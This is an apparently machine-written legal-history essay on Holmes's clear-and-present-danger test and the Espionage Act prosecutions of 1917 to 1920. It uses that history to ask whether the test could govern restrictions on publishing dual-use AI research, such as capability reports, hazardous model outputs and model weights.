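# The clear-and-present-danger test and the publication of dangerous AI research

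## Schenck v. United States and the question about AI research

The clear-and-present-danger test is a rule of US constitutional law under which the First Amendment does not protect words that, in their circumstances, create a clear and present danger of a harm that Congress has the power to prevent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. announced it for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Schenck v. United States* in March 1919, when the Court upheld the convictions of two Philadelphia socialists who had mailed leaflets against the military draft to men awaiting induction. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court replaced the test for advocacy with a stricter rule, under which the government may punish advocacy only when it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce such action (quoted in David Asp, *Schenck v. United States*, First Amendment Encyclopedia).

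Does the 1919 test give a usable rule for when a government may restrict the publication of AI research? Many results in the field are dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. At first sight the test suits them rather well, since it depends on how dangerous a publication is in its setting, not on the opinion it expresses.

The rule could be "usable" in two senses. A US court might apply it to a real dispute, or it might be a good rule for a legislature to enact or a laboratory to adopt as its publication policy. The 1969 decision bears mostly on what courts can do. Even there, its application to a technical paper is arguable, because the decision concerned advocacy and technical papers usually advocate nothing. A laboratory can adopt a test that the courts have dropped, provided the test is a good one.

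### Four kinds of AI publication

AI publications differ greatly in how much work a malicious reader would still have to do, so it helps to distinguish four kinds.

The least direct is a training or inference method, which is a way to build a model or get better answers from an existing one. A paper might explain, for instance, how to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. This is capability research, a term that covers both work that makes AI systems more capable and work that shows what they can do. Someone bent on harm gets little from the paper alone, because they would still need engineers, computers, a model and a harmful use for it.

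Capability research also includes reports of what a model can do in a hazardous field, such as virology or computer intrusion. These reports often focus on uplift, which is how much a tool or publication raises a person's ability to cause a given harm over what they could do without it. The reports are awkward because the same fact that warns a health ministry about a model also advertises the model to a would-be poisoner.

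A concrete hazardous product of a model, such as the discovery of an unpatched flaw in widely used software or a design for a pathogen, is a different matter because the model has already done part of the work needed to cause harm. How much work remains varies a lot. A skilled intruder may be able to exploit a software flaw the same day, while somebody still has to turn a pathogen design into a living organism in a laboratory.

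Model weights, finally, are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer who publishes weights gives others the capability itself, without being able to foresee every use, and nobody can recall the copies. Weights also resemble ordinary speech less than anything else discussed here, and it is open to dispute whether the First Amendment covers them at all.

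### Stopping a publication and punishing it afterwards

A government can restrict any of these in two ways. Prior restraint stops a publication before it appears, through an order or a licence requirement. Subsequent punishment imposes a penalty after publication. US courts treat prior restraint as the worse of the two, for reasons that go back to English history. Until 1695, English law required a licence for every press and printer, and nobody could publish without the approval of state or church authorities, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*. The struggle for a free press was a struggle against that system. US courts therefore begin with a heavy presumption against any prior restraint, and the government has to justify the restraint.

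Another argument is practical. A censor acts on a prediction before anyone has read the text and may never have to persuade a jury, whereas a prosecutor has to prove a crime, and by then the public has had a chance to read the text.

For a long time many lawyers followed the English jurist William Blackstone and thought the First Amendment barred only censorship in advance, not punishment after publication. Holmes had suggested as much in *Patterson v. Colorado* (1907), but Martin Shapiro notes in the encyclopedia entry *Schenck v. United States* that Holmes gave up this position in 1919. James Madison had rejected it much earlier. In a passage that Oregon State University reproduces from a later Supreme Court opinion, he argued that a free press needed exemption from legislative restraint as well as from executive censorship. The defence lawyers in *Schenck* asked in their *Brief of Plaintiffs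 in Error* how a writer could be free to discuss the government if saying too much could mean twenty years in prison. They argued that severe punishment would stop political discussion as effectively as a censor.

The preference for punishment over restraint creates a problem for AI that it did not create for leaflets. Punishing a developer after a release does not retrieve the weights, nor does punishment retrieve a pathogen design once strangers have copied it. The threat of punishment may deter the next release, but only a prior restraint can keep the current one out of circulation, and US courts like prior restraints least of all. *Schenck* offers limited help with the problem because it was a punishment case in which no court ordered the socialists to stop printing.

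### The leaflet and the prosecution

Congress passed the Espionage Act on June 15, 1917, about two months after the United States entered the First World War. Section 3 created three wartime offences: making false statements with intent to interfere with the armed forces; willfully causing or attempting to cause insubordination, disloyalty, mutiny or refusal of duty in those forces; and willfully obstructing recruitment or enlistment. The maximum penalty was a $10,000 fine and twenty years in prison. Section 4 punished conspiracy to commit these offences if at least one conspirator had acted to carry it out. Another part of the Act barred material that violated it from the mails.

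President Woodrow Wilson's administration wanted the Espionage Act to make it a crime to publish, during the war, any information that the president declared might help the enemy. The House rejected that clause by 184 to 144, as Philip Dynia recounts in the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The clause resembles a law against publishing dangerous AI findings, since it would have punished people for publishing useful information. Other sections of the Act that Congress passed did punish some disclosures of national defence information, but the case against Schenck rested on Section 3, which concerned lies, disloyalty and obstruction. Holmes therefore did not have to decide in *Schenck* whether Congress could forbid the publication of true and useful facts.

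Socialist Party members in Philadelphia first handed out antidraft circulars door to door, but turned to the mail after residents attacked them and police rounded them up, according to the introduction to Teaching American History's *Wake Up America!* (1917), which reprints the leaflet. On August 13, 1917, the party's executive committee resolved to print 15,000 copies of new text on the back of an existing leaflet and mail them to men who had passed the exemption boards, the local bodies that examined draftees. Newspapers were publishing those men's names and addresses, which gave the party a mailing list. Charles Schenck, the general secretary, arranged the printing, and the committee allowed him $125 for postage.

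On the first side of the leaflet, the socialists quoted the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and involuntary servitude, and argued that conscription violated it. They asked readers to write to their congressman and to sign a petition for repeal at the party's office. On the second side, under the heading "Assert Your Rights!", they claimed that officials violated the Constitution by refusing to recognise a citizen's right to oppose the draft, and that silent consent helped to support a conspiracy against the people's rights. They never explicitly told men to refuse induction. The closest they came was "Do not submit to intimidation", which appears between the request to write to Congress and a reminder that citizens may demand the repeal of any law. Waimberg (2015), in *Schenck v. United States*, describes the leaflets as instructing recruits to resist the draft. The jury evidently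 read them that way too, though that reading requires some inference.

At the end of August, federal agents searched the party's headquarters. They took the committee's minute book, bundles of the leaflet, and newspaper clippings listing men accepted for the draft. Schenck said he had had fifteen or sixteen thousand copies printed, but the evidence at trial showed a much smaller mailing. Many hundreds of envelopes had been mailed, and the postal authorities had refused to carry a bundle of about 610. Ten drafted men testified. Some had received the leaflet at home, and others first opened their envelopes on the witness stand.

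A grand jury indicted five people on September 15. The trial judge directed the jury to acquit three of them for lack of evidence (Thompson, 1918, *United States v. Schenck*). On December 20, the jury convicted Schenck and Elizabeth Baer, a doctor who had kept the minutes. The counts were conspiracy to violate the Act by causing insubordination and obstructing recruitment, conspiracy to misuse the mails, and misusing the mails. Schenck was sentenced to six months, and Waimberg gives the same term for Baer.

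The prosecution never showed that the leaflet had kept anyone out of the army. Defence counsel asked the judge to tell the jury to acquit if the government had shown no injury to the United States, but the judge refused. Counsel had some authority for the request. In an Indiana case of March 1918, a federal judge had told the prosecution that it must find someone who would have entered the service if the defendant had not induced him to stay out. Under that demanding rule, Schenck would have gone free.

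### What Holmes wrote

In *Schenck v. United States*, Holmes (1919) granted that the first side of the leaflet was, at least in form, confined to peaceful measures such as a petition. But he reasoned that the defendants would not have sent it unless they meant it to have some effect, and he could not see what effect it might have on drafted men except to influence them to obstruct the draft. He then turned to the First Amendment and conceded that in many places and in ordinary times, the defendants would have had a constitutional right to say everything they had said.

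The setting removed the right. Holmes wrote that the question in every case is whether the words, given their nature and circumstances, "create a clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress may prevent. He added that this was a matter of "proximity and degree", and that no court could protect some wartime statements that would be lawful in peacetime. The passage is about a paragraph long and contains four elements, to which Holmes gave very unequal attention.

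Under Schenck, whether words are lawful depends mostly on the circumstances, and the same words that were lawful in peacetime became criminal in wartime. The idea applies fairly easily to research. A paper on training methods might be harmless while only a few companies own the computers needed to use it, but much less so once such computers are common. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a paper's text alone whether it is safe to publish.

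The harm must be one that Congress has a right to prevent. Obstruction of the draft qualified because Congress may raise armies. An epidemic or an attack on a power grid would also qualify, so this requirement will rarely protect an AI publication from restriction. It mainly guards against laws aimed at something no legislature should suppress, such as embarrassment to officials.

Proximity and degree can together be called the proximity requirement, which concerns how close the harm is to the speech in time and in the chain of causes. Holmes did not say how to measure closeness or show how the leaflet met the requirement. One can argue that it did, since the recipients were men whom the draft boards had already accepted and who were waiting for orders. But each man still had to receive the leaflet, read it, find it convincing and then risk prison by acting on it. Although the test's whole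 content lies in how it is applied, Holmes stated it, remarked on the war and affirmed the convictions without examining any of these steps.

Holmes's famous sentence about "clear and present danger" does not mention intent. A few lines later, he says that if the act, its tendency and the intent behind it are the same, he sees no reason why only success should make the act a crime. A reader therefore has to infer the intent requirement, which concerns what the speaker aimed at or knew, from the rest of the opinion and from the word "willfully" in the statute.

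The word "tendency" in that passage has caused confusion ever since. Most US courts of the time used a looser standard called bad tendency, under which the government could punish speech if it tended to produce harm, however remotely. Dynia reports that many scholars think Holmes did not intend to replace that standard and simply gave it another name. The opinion can be read either way. The words "clear", "present" and "proximity" suggest a stricter standard, but the result would have been the same under the older one.

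### From attempted crimes to dangerous speech

In June 1922 the law professor Zechariah Chafee wrote to ask Holmes where the test had come from. Holmes answered that he had thought hard about criminal attempts, in his treatise *The Common Law* (1881) and later as a judge. Bloustein (1989), in *Criminal Attempts and the Clear and Present Danger Theory*, traced the connection to criminal attempts through Holmes's earlier work, and this connection explains much of what is puzzling in the opinion.

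When someone tries to commit a crime and fails, lawyers have to decide how close the person must have come to completing it before the state may intervene. Holmes thought this depended on how near the danger was, how great the harm would be and how much alarm people felt. In *Commonwealth v. Kennedy* (1897), a Massachusetts case, the defendant had put rat poison under the crossbar of another person's moustache cup. Holmes assumed, for the sake of argument, that the dose was too small to kill, but still upheld the conviction for attempted murder. He reasoned that because poisoning is so grave, liability may begin further from the completed crime than it would for a lighter offence.

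The defendant in *Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901) had arranged combustibles in a building, tried to pay someone to light them, then set off to do it himself but changed his mind on the way. The court overturned the conviction on a technical point of pleading, but Holmes thought the preparations were near enough to arson to count as an attempt. By 1905, in an antitrust case against Swift and Company, he was already using the words "proximity and degree".

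These cases make the missing proof in *Schenck* look less like an oversight. A prosecutor can convict someone of attempted arson without showing that anything burned, and Holmes likewise thought the government could convict Schenck without showing that anyone had resisted the draft.

But the same body of law makes the question of intent harder for the government. Holmes had divided attempts into two classes. Some acts, like firing a gun into a crowd, will do harm in the ordinary course of events without a further step by anyone, and the law presumes that people who commit them intend the natural results. Other acts, like gathering the unlit combustibles, do harm only if someone takes a further step. For these, the prosecution must prove actual intent, because the intent makes the further step likely.

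A leaflet plainly belongs with the combustibles, so by Holmes's own theory the government had to prove that Schenck meant to obstruct the draft. The trial judge had quite fairly asked the jury to decide whether the purpose was to win repeal through Congress or to obstruct recruitment. Holmes was vaguer. He inferred the purpose from the leaflet's expected effect on its readers, and added that the defendants did not deny that a jury could find against them. Bloustein checked the defence brief and found that counsel had conceded this only for a separate argument about who had taken part in the conspiracy. He concludes, persuasively, that Holmes "fudged" by applying actual intent in one sentence and presumed intent in the next.

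The analogy to attempt law has another weakness, which matters more for research. In *Peaslee*, the defendant or someone he was trying to hire had to take the missing step, so his intent was good evidence about whether it would happen. With a publication, a stranger has to take that step. Schenck's lawyers made a similar argument, that a thief cannot excuse himself by saying that John Jones persuaded him to steal. If anything supported the analogy in 1919, it was the mailing list. Choosing men already accepted for service was evidence of a purpose and made that purpose more likely to succeed. A researcher who posts a paper on a public website does not choose readers this way, and the researcher's intentions have little effect on what a stranger does with the paper.

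The reasoning in *Kennedy* should worry anyone who hopes the test will protect researchers. If graver harms justify earlier intervention, a pandemic would justify very early intervention, and the proximity requirement could shrink to almost nothing. Holmes left the severity of the harm out of his 1919 formula, but that reasoning was already in the cases he drew on.

Shapiro traces two further consequences to the test's origin in the law of attempts. Because the link between words and crime became a question of degree, judges gained a great deal of discretion, and critics have long complained that this left speakers at their mercy. Some later advocates of judicial restraint also argued that the test applied only when a statute banned conduct and the government prosecuted speech as a step towards that conduct. If the legislature had banned a class of speech directly, they said, it had already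 judged the danger itself. On that view, the test would apply to a prosecution for assisting an attack but not to a statute that expressly banned publishing pathogen designs.

### The theatre

In the opinion's most famous words, Holmes described a man "falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic". People usually misquote this as saying that you can't shout fire in a crowded theatre. The popular version adds the crowd and, as the free speech organisation FIRE points out, omits that the shout is false and that a panic follows. Nobody would want a person to keep quiet if there were a fire, or if they honestly thought there was one.

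Holmes's example was more realistic in 1919 than it sounds now. False alarms in theatres had killed hundreds of people in Britain and the United States over the preceding decades, and Holmes seems to have taken the comparison from a federal prosecutor in Cleveland. It has since become what *Falsely Shouting Fire* (2024) calls a meme, and critics blame it for encouraging too narrow a view of free speech.

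Holmes's analogy of falsely shouting fire in a theatre was a strange choice for Schenck's case. The leaflet was mostly opinion, which is not true or false in the way a fire alarm is. Draftees had days to consider its argument, while people in a panic run without weighing one. The theatre example also involves harm that has already happened, and the government could not show that Schenck's leaflet had caused any.

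The comparison to falsely shouting fire fits AI research even less well, because the publications that cause the most concern are accurate. A false pathogen design is of little use to anyone. An honest report that a model can help with a dangerous task is closer to a warning about a real fire, though people who want to do harm can also learn from it where to find help. The comparison covers only a publisher who invents an alarming result and sets off an immediate reaction, which is a small part of the problem.

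### Learned Hand's rule

Another judge had already tried a different approach to the same statute. In the summer of 1917, the postmaster of New York, Thomas Patten, refused to carry the August issue of *The Masses*, a socialist magazine that attacked the war and the draft. The publisher asked a federal court for an injunction, and Hand (1917) granted it in *Masses Pub. Co. v. Patten*.

Learned Hand conceded nearly all of the government's claims about consequences, agreeing that such attacks weakened morale at home and might well make soldiers more inclined to disobey. He was also willing to assume that Congress could suppress them in wartime. He asked whether it had done so in the Espionage Act, and he thought a statute would have to be much clearer before a court read it as outlawing hostile criticism.

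Hand therefore based his test on the words themselves. He defined counselling a man to do something as urging on him that it is his duty or his interest to do it. Under this test, a speaker who does not urge others to resist the law has not attempted to cause its violation, even if some listeners then violate it. Hand allowed that urging could be indirect, and he read the magazine in the sense least favourable to it. One poem praised Emma Goldman and Alexander Berkman, radicals then in prison. He decided that the poem held them up for admiration, but that one can admire a hero without feeling any duty to follow him.

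An appeals court reversed the decision the same year, and the encyclopedia entry *Masses Publishing Company v. Patten* notes that Hand abandoned the position many years later. Dynia nevertheless counts it among the roots of the present rule on advocacy.

Schenck might have gone free under Hand's test. The leaflet urged petitions and the assertion of rights, and a judge who took Hand's distinction seriously could have ruled for him on that basis. But it also told men already accepted for the army that they must do their share and not submit to intimidation. Because Hand allowed that urging could be indirect, a prosecutor could have argued that this passage indirectly urged them to break the law.

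Hand's approach has a clear advantage for authors deciding whether to publish, because they can check a text against it without predicting what readers will do or how the war will go. Hand thought this mattered, and wrote that English-speaking freedom had depended in no small part on making the state say exactly which conduct broke the law. Under Holmes's test, authors have to guess about their readers, the state of the world and the attitude of a future judge.

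But Hand's rule gains this advantage by ignoring consequences, which is a serious drawback for technical work. Much of the worry about AI findings concerns crime-facilitating information, which is true information that helps a reader commit a crime, whether or not the publisher urges it. Hand was interpreting a statute on disloyalty and the draft, not addressing information of that kind. If his rule were applied to research, a working pathogen design printed without comment would be protected as fully as a paper on cheaper training, because neither urges anyone to do anything. Under Holmes's test, vague as it is, a judge could at least treat them differently.

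## 1919 to 1927: How courts and officials used the test in the First Red Scare

Federal prosecutors brought more than 2,000 cases under the Espionage Act and its 1918 amendment, most of them under Section 3, and won at least 1,055 convictions, according to Strassfeld's *Espionage Act (1917) and Sedition Act (1918)*. They convicted no one of spying or sabotage under the Act during the war. The Supreme Court heard appeals from these cases in 1919 and 1920, during the First Red Scare, when many Americans feared a communist revolution at home.

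The First Amendment Encyclopedia gives a conviction rate of nearly 45 percent, while Strassfeld's figures suggest about half. The official figures were hard to interpret at the time. In April 1919 the National Civil Liberties Bureau complained that the attorney general was counting prosecutions, many of which had several defendants, and had refused its requests for newer numbers. Hellraisers Journal's *National Civil Liberties Bureau Corrects Attorney General on Number of Political Prisoners* reprints the complaint.

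A critic's chances of prosecution depended heavily on where he lived. Nearly half the cases came from 13 of the 87 federal districts, mostly in western states where the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a militant labour union, was active. Prosecutors charged 103 people in North Dakota and five in Massachusetts, which had more than six times the population. North Dakota's rate per head was therefore more than 120 times as high under the same statute. It seems unlikely that differences in how dangerous the speech was explain a gap that large. Attorney General Thomas Gregory had given local prosecutors wide discretion, and some used it far more than others.

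Chafee (1920), in *Freedom of Speech*, counted at least eleven people with ten-year sentences, six with fifteen-year sentences and twenty-four with twenty-year sentences. He left out the main IWW trial and many unreported cases. By comparison, he noted, English judges had given no one more than four years for sedition during the panic over the French Revolution.

Few prisoners served such terms in full. According to EBSCO, Gregory was recommending clemency for nearly two hundred of them by March 1919. President Wilson cut many sentences to a small fraction of their original length, and President Coolidge released the last wartime prisoners in December 1923. The clemency suggests that the government soon thought the punishments excessive, though it does not prove that the speech had been harmless.

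### Trials before Schenck

Holmes announced the clear-and-present-danger test in March 1919, after the war had ended and trial courts had heard almost all the Espionage Act cases. Most of this record is therefore not evidence about the test. The lower courts did most to settle what the Act meant in wartime, as *Social Conflict and Control, Protest and Repression (USA)* in 1914-1918-online notes, and they mostly relied on the bad-tendency test.

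Rabban (2018), in *The State of Free Speech Doctrine in 1917*, found that that standard was already the most common judicial approach to speech cases before the war, and that Holmes had written some of the most restrictive earlier decisions.

According to Chafee, after an appeals court rejected Learned Hand's reading of the Act, trial judges dropped the requirement of nearness that they would have applied to any other attempted crime. They still required proof of intent, but told juries that they could infer it from the probable effect of the words. The intent requirement therefore no longer protected anyone whose words the jury disliked, because a juror who found an article discouraging could decide that it tended to hinder recruiting, then treat that tendency as proof that the author meant to do so.

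Gilbert Roe, a lawyer for the Free Speech League, had told a House committee in 1917 that the law presumes people to intend the necessary consequences of their acts. He predicted that in wartime juries would convict whenever a federal prosecutor asked, according to Rabban (1983) in *The Emergence of Modern First Amendment Doctrine*.

The results could be absurd. Clarence Waldron, a Vermont clergyman, was sentenced to fifteen years in prison for giving five people a pamphlet arguing that Christians may not fight. The five included a woman, another clergyman and two men apparently too old to serve. Robert Goldstein made a film about the American Revolution that showed British soldiers bayoneting women and children. A Los Angeles jury convicted him of attempting to cause insubordination in the armed forces, though the government had not shown that any soldier or sailor was in the audience. The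 judge sentenced him to ten years, which President Wilson later reduced to three.

Chafee's best argument against relying on intent used the fact that the government had spent $640 million on aeroplanes during the war without getting a single one to France. Under the trial courts' rule, an editor who published this in the hope of turning readers against the war would have committed a crime, while an editor who wanted better aeroplanes would not, even though the public would have learned the same useful fact from either of them. Nobody prosecuted an editor for reporting it, but the example is close to the problem of a dual-use finding, because an author's motives are little help in judging whether readers are better off with the information.

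Juries were unwilling to make such distinctions. Charles Amidon, a federal judge in North Dakota who read the Act narrowly, had known many of his jurors for thirty years as sober businessmen. In the first months of the war, he wrote, they looked back at him "with the savagery of wild animals". Meanwhile, volunteer societies with hundreds of thousands of members were hunting for spies, and some of those members could end up on juries. About a month before the armistice, Gregory ordered prosecutors to get his approval before taking a case under the 1918 amendment to a grand jury, but the order came too late to make much difference.

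### The Post Office

Officials could also suppress a publication without a jury. The Espionage Act let the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, refuse to carry anything he thought violated it, and he stopped fifteen publications within a month. According to Milestone Documents' *Sedition Act*, 74 newspapers lost mailing privileges during the war.

Burleson would refuse to carry one issue of a magazine, then withdraw its cheap postal rate on the ground that it had missed an issue and was no longer a regular periodical. That could ruin a small publisher. He stopped one journal for arguing that the government should raise more money from taxes and less from loans, and a Catholic newspaper for reprinting Thomas Jefferson's opinion that Ireland should be a republic. He also banned a book by the economist Thorstein Veblen that the government's propaganda committee had recommended for its damaging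 information about Germany.

Burleson did not have to show that any of this created a clear and present danger. According to Chafee, no court overruled him during the war after Hand's decision was reversed. Some judges would intervene only if he was clearly wrong, and others refused to help a publisher who opposed the war. Excluding a publication from the mail was close to prior restraint in practice, although courts did not treat it that way. This shows that a legal test may accomplish little when an official controls distribution and judges will not examine his decisions.

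Congress had refused the president a similar power over military information. Rabban thinks it treated the two proposals differently because Wilson's clause would have covered facts, whoever printed them, and so threatened the major newspapers. The postal clause was better suited to angry socialist pamphlets, which had little support in Congress. Meyer London, a socialist congressman from New York, warned his colleagues that they were protecting the powerful papers and exposing "the little fellow". Rabban thinks most of them fully understood this. The legal historian Geoffrey Stone reads the same debates more charitably, and thinks Congress never meant the Act to suppress general criticism of the war.

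### Frohwerk and Debs

A week after *Schenck*, on March 10, 1919, the Court decided two more Espionage Act appeals. Holmes again wrote for a unanimous Court.

Jacob Frohwerk was sentenced to ten years in prison for helping to publish twelve articles criticising the war and the draft in the *Missouri Staats Zeitung*, a German-language newspaper. Unlike Schenck, he had apparently made no special effort to reach drafted men, and even the Justice Department doubted whether the articles advocated obstruction or only a change of policy. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Frohwerk v. United States (1919)* notes that Holmes affirmed people's right to criticise the government in wartime. But the trial record was thin, and Holmes said it was impossible to rule out that the paper had circulated where "a little breath would be enough to kindle a flame".

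Holmes applied a test of clear danger without identifying any readers who were ready to resist the draft. The Court instead assumed the danger from the circumstances of war. It was enough that such readers might have existed and that the publishers might have known about them, so the lack of evidence in effect counted against Frohwerk.

Eugene Debs was much better known. He had won almost a million votes as the Socialist candidate for president in 1912. In June 1918 he spoke in Canton, Ohio, mainly about socialism. He praised comrades convicted of helping a man avoid draft registration, and said that the working class supplied the corpses in wars it never got to vote on. He told his listeners that they were fit for something better than slavery and cannon fodder, but he did not urge them to resist the draft.

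In the Supreme Court's *Debs v. United States* (1919), Holmes treated Debs's own words as evidence of intent. Debs had said that he must be prudent and might not be able to say all he thought. Holmes took this as a hint that the audience could infer more than Debs said. Debs had also told the jury, "I abhor war", and admitted to obstructing the war in a general sense. Holmes thought the jury could conclude that Debs opposed this particular war and expressed that opposition so that its natural and intended effect would be to obstruct recruiting.

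The Debs opinion does not mention clear and present danger. The trial judge had told the jury to convict only if the words had a "natural tendency and reasonably probable effect" of obstructing recruitment and Debs specifically intended that result. Holmes called these instructions careful and upheld the ten-year sentence. Chafee, who admired the new test, could not see how Debs would have been guilty under it. He also argued that the Court should have overturned any conviction where the judge had not told the jury to look for such a danger, as the judge in Debs's trial had not.

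Debs stayed in prison until President Harding commuted his sentence in December 1921. Scholars generally regard the ruling against him as a low point in the protection of wartime speech, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *Debs v. United States*.

### Holmes's dissent in Abrams

Holmes had voted to uphold the earlier convictions, but in November 1919 he dissented in *Abrams v. United States*. The defendants were Russian-born radicals in New York who had printed about 5,000 copies of two leaflets in August 1918 and thrown some from a window. The leaflets, one in English and one in Yiddish, attacked Wilson for sending troops to Russia after the revolution. The Yiddish one told munitions workers that they were making bullets to murder Russians as well as Germans, and called for a general strike.

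In *Abrams et al. v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld sentences of up to twenty years, although there was no evidence that any worker had gone on strike. Justice John Clarke, writing for the majority, stressed that the leaflets had appeared in a major port while soldiers and supplies were leaving from it every day. The defendants argued that they only wanted to protect the Russian Revolution. Clarke answered that people must be held to have intended the likely effects of their acts, and that a general strike would also have hindered the war with Germany. Weinrib (2020) recounts that at sentencing one defendant, Samuel Lipman, said he was suffering for his commitment to the truth, though less than his comrade Jacob Schwartz, who had died.

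Holmes dissented, and Justice Louis Brandeis joined him. The 1918 amendment punished people who urged a cut in war production only if they intended to hinder the war. Holmes read this requirement strictly, arguing that a person intends a result only when it is the aim of the act, and that foreseeing it is not enough. He imagined a patriot who thinks the country is wasting money on aeroplanes and persuades it to make fewer. Even if the war effort suffers, the patriot did not intend the harm. Holmes thought the defendants likewise aimed to help Russia, not to help Germany win.

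He also tightened the proximity requirement. The government could punish speech that produced or was intended to produce a "clear and imminent danger" of bringing about certain harms "forthwith". He wrote that nobody could suppose a silly leaflet by an unknown man presented any immediate danger to the war effort.

Holmes's wording is ambiguous. He wrote that Congress could limit opinion only where there was a present danger of immediate evil *or* an intent to bring it about. Read literally, this might allow the government to punish a harmless crank with bad intentions, or a well-meaning author whose words were dangerous. Holmes partly accepted the first possibility when he assumed that the government could punish even this leaflet if the defendants had published it to obstruct the war. Researchers rarely intend harm, so whether they could be punished would depend almost entirely on whether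 danger alone was enough.

The dissent is most famous for its defence of "free trade in ideas". Holmes argued that people who realise that time has overturned many deeply held beliefs may come to think that the best test of an idea's truth is its power to win acceptance in open competition. This is a good reason to let socialists argue with capitalists, but a much weaker reason to print a working pathogen design, which is dangerous because it is correct. Holmes seems to have been aware of this limit, since he noted near the end that he was speaking only of "expressions of opinion and exhortations", which were all the case involved. Anyone who quotes the dissent to defend publishing technical information therefore needs an argument that Holmes did not make.

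### Why Holmes changed

Historians have argued for decades about whether and why Holmes changed his views on free speech between March and November 1919. The legal scholar David Bogen argued in 1982 that the *Abrams* dissent sounds different mainly because Holmes was frustrated that people had misread *Schenck*. The dissent supports Bogen's reading, since Holmes wrote that he had never seen any reason to doubt the March decisions and was still reasoning from the law of attempts.

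Most historians think Holmes's views really changed, and that his critics had a lot to do with it. Hand had been writing to him about free speech. In May, the law professor Ernst Freund attacked the *Debs* decision in the *New Republic*. Chafee then argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that *Schenck* had made punishment for bad tendency impossible. Thomas Healy adds a more personal story in *The Great Dissent* (2013), one of two books that Wasserman examines in *Holmes and Brennan* (2016). Holmes's younger friends pressed him about free speech for months, and two of them, Harold Laski and Felix Frankfurter, were themselves under attack at Harvard for their politics.

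Rabban accepts that Holmes changed his view and offers a reason he denied it. Rabban argues that Chafee misread *Schenck* by finding in it a protection for speech that Holmes had not intended. This misreading let Holmes reject the bad-tendency test in November without admitting that he had relied on it in March.

Bogen's position is hard to accept when *Debs* is compared with *Abrams*. The leaflet in *Abrams* explicitly asked munitions workers to strike, while Debs had not asked his audience to do anything so definite. Yet Holmes was willing to let a jury infer intent in *Debs* but not in *Abrams*. The statutes explain part of the difference, since the 1918 amendment spelled out the intent it required, but the *Debs* jury also had to find a specific intent. Holmes had probably become more worried about suppressing speech.

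Within eight months, Holmes reached opposite results using nearly the same words, which suggests that his attitude to the risk affected the results much more than the formula did. This is a problem for anyone who wants to borrow the test. According to Rabban, Chafee and Brandeis both seem to have preferred Hand's focus on the words. They promoted Holmes's phrase because it was one of the few hints of tolerance that the Supreme Court had given them.

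Brandeis tried to give the test some procedural force by requiring judges, and not only frightened juries, to examine the danger. In *Schaefer v. United States* (1920), the Court upheld the convictions of three men at the *Philadelphia Tageblatt*, a German-language newspaper that couldn't afford a telegraph service and copied and shortened other papers' stories. One of the supposed crimes was translating a senator's prediction of bread lines as a prediction of bread riots. Brandeis, dissenting, argued that a judge must take a case away from the jury if nobody judging calmly could find a clear and present danger, and that an appeals court must correct a judge who fails to do so.

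### The bombs and the raids

The government's fears had some basis. German agents had sabotaged American munitions before the United States entered the war, and some of the people prosecutors charged had meant to obstruct the draft. A lawyer for many of the defendants told Chafee that a few clients had privately admitted it.

In late April 1919, anarchists mailed about three dozen bombs to politicians, judges and businessmen. One blew off the hands of a former senator's maid. On the evening of June 2, bombs exploded in eight cities, including one at the Washington home of the new attorney general, A. Mitchell Palmer, which killed the man carrying it. In September 1920, a bomb on Wall Street killed more than thirty people. It was reasonable for officials to take revolutionary talk seriously in those months.

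But the bombings cannot justify the wartime sentences, most of which judges had imposed before the attacks. They are also poor evidence about the speech the government punished. Investigators suspected a small group of anarchists who followed Luigi Galleani, but no one was ever convicted of the attacks. The people imprisoned for their speech had mostly written or spoken in public under their own names.

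Supporters of the 1918 amendment also argued that it protected dissenters from mobs. Vigilantes had lynched two people and tarred and feathered many more, and supporters said the public might do worse if the law did nothing. Chafee replied that twenty years in prison was a very queer kind of protection. Many defendants also remained free on bail until the war ended and only then went to prison. If their speech had been an immediate danger, the government had left them free to speak while the danger lasted and punished them after it had passed.

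Palmer responded to the bombs mainly with deportation. In November 1919, the Department of Justice (1919) sent the Senate a report on its investigations of people advising anarchy, sedition and the forcible overthrow of the government. On November 7 and again on January 2, 1920, federal agents rounded up thousands of suspected radicals, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *WWI Over, But U.S. Still Prosecutes Draft Evaders*. Immigration law allowed officials to expel non-citizens for belonging to a revolutionary organisation, without a jury and without connecting them to any planned act of violence.

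The Palmer raids had a precedent in September 1917, when agents searched IWW offices and homes in 33 cities for evidence of collusion with Germany. They found none, but a grand jury indicted 166 of the union's officers, as The Saturday Evening Post's *How the Espionage Act Went Too Far* (2022) recounts. In May 1920, after the Palmer raids, lawyers including Roscoe Pound, the dean of Harvard Law School, wrote a report for the National Popular Government League (1920) that accused the Justice Department of repeatedly breaking the law. Louis Post, the acting secretary of labor, cancelled more than a thousand of the deportation warrants.

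Palmer had warned of a revolutionary uprising on May 1, 1920. The day passed quietly, which finally embarrassed him, and he never recovered his credibility.

In the speech trials, prosecutors did not have to say when the harm would occur, so nobody could check later whether they had been right. If recruiting went well, officials could credit the prosecutions. After 27 South Dakota farmers received prison sentences of more than a year for sending state officials a petition against the draft, Gregory described the case as one of the greatest deterrents to hostile propaganda. He then conceded on appeal that the convictions were wrong. A regulator who blocks an AI paper could likewise claim for years to have prevented an attack, because the absence of an attack would not show whether the paper was dangerous.

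### Gitlow and the legislature's judgment

State governments went further than Congress. Between 1917 and 1920, twenty states and two territories passed criminal syndicalism laws, which made it a crime to advocate violence as a means of political or industrial change, and often to join a group that advocated it. New York already had a similar law against criminal anarchy, passed after President McKinley's assassination.

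A New York jury convicted Benjamin Gitlow under the state's criminal anarchy law for helping to publish the "Left Wing Manifesto" in July 1919, a month after the bomb at Attorney General Palmer's house. The manifesto called for mass strikes leading to revolution and a dictatorship of the proletariat. Gitlow's group printed about 16,000 copies, and the prosecution offered no evidence that they had any effect. Intent was easy to prove, since the manifesto plainly favoured revolution and the statute punished advocating it. The judge sentenced Gitlow to five to ten years in prison.

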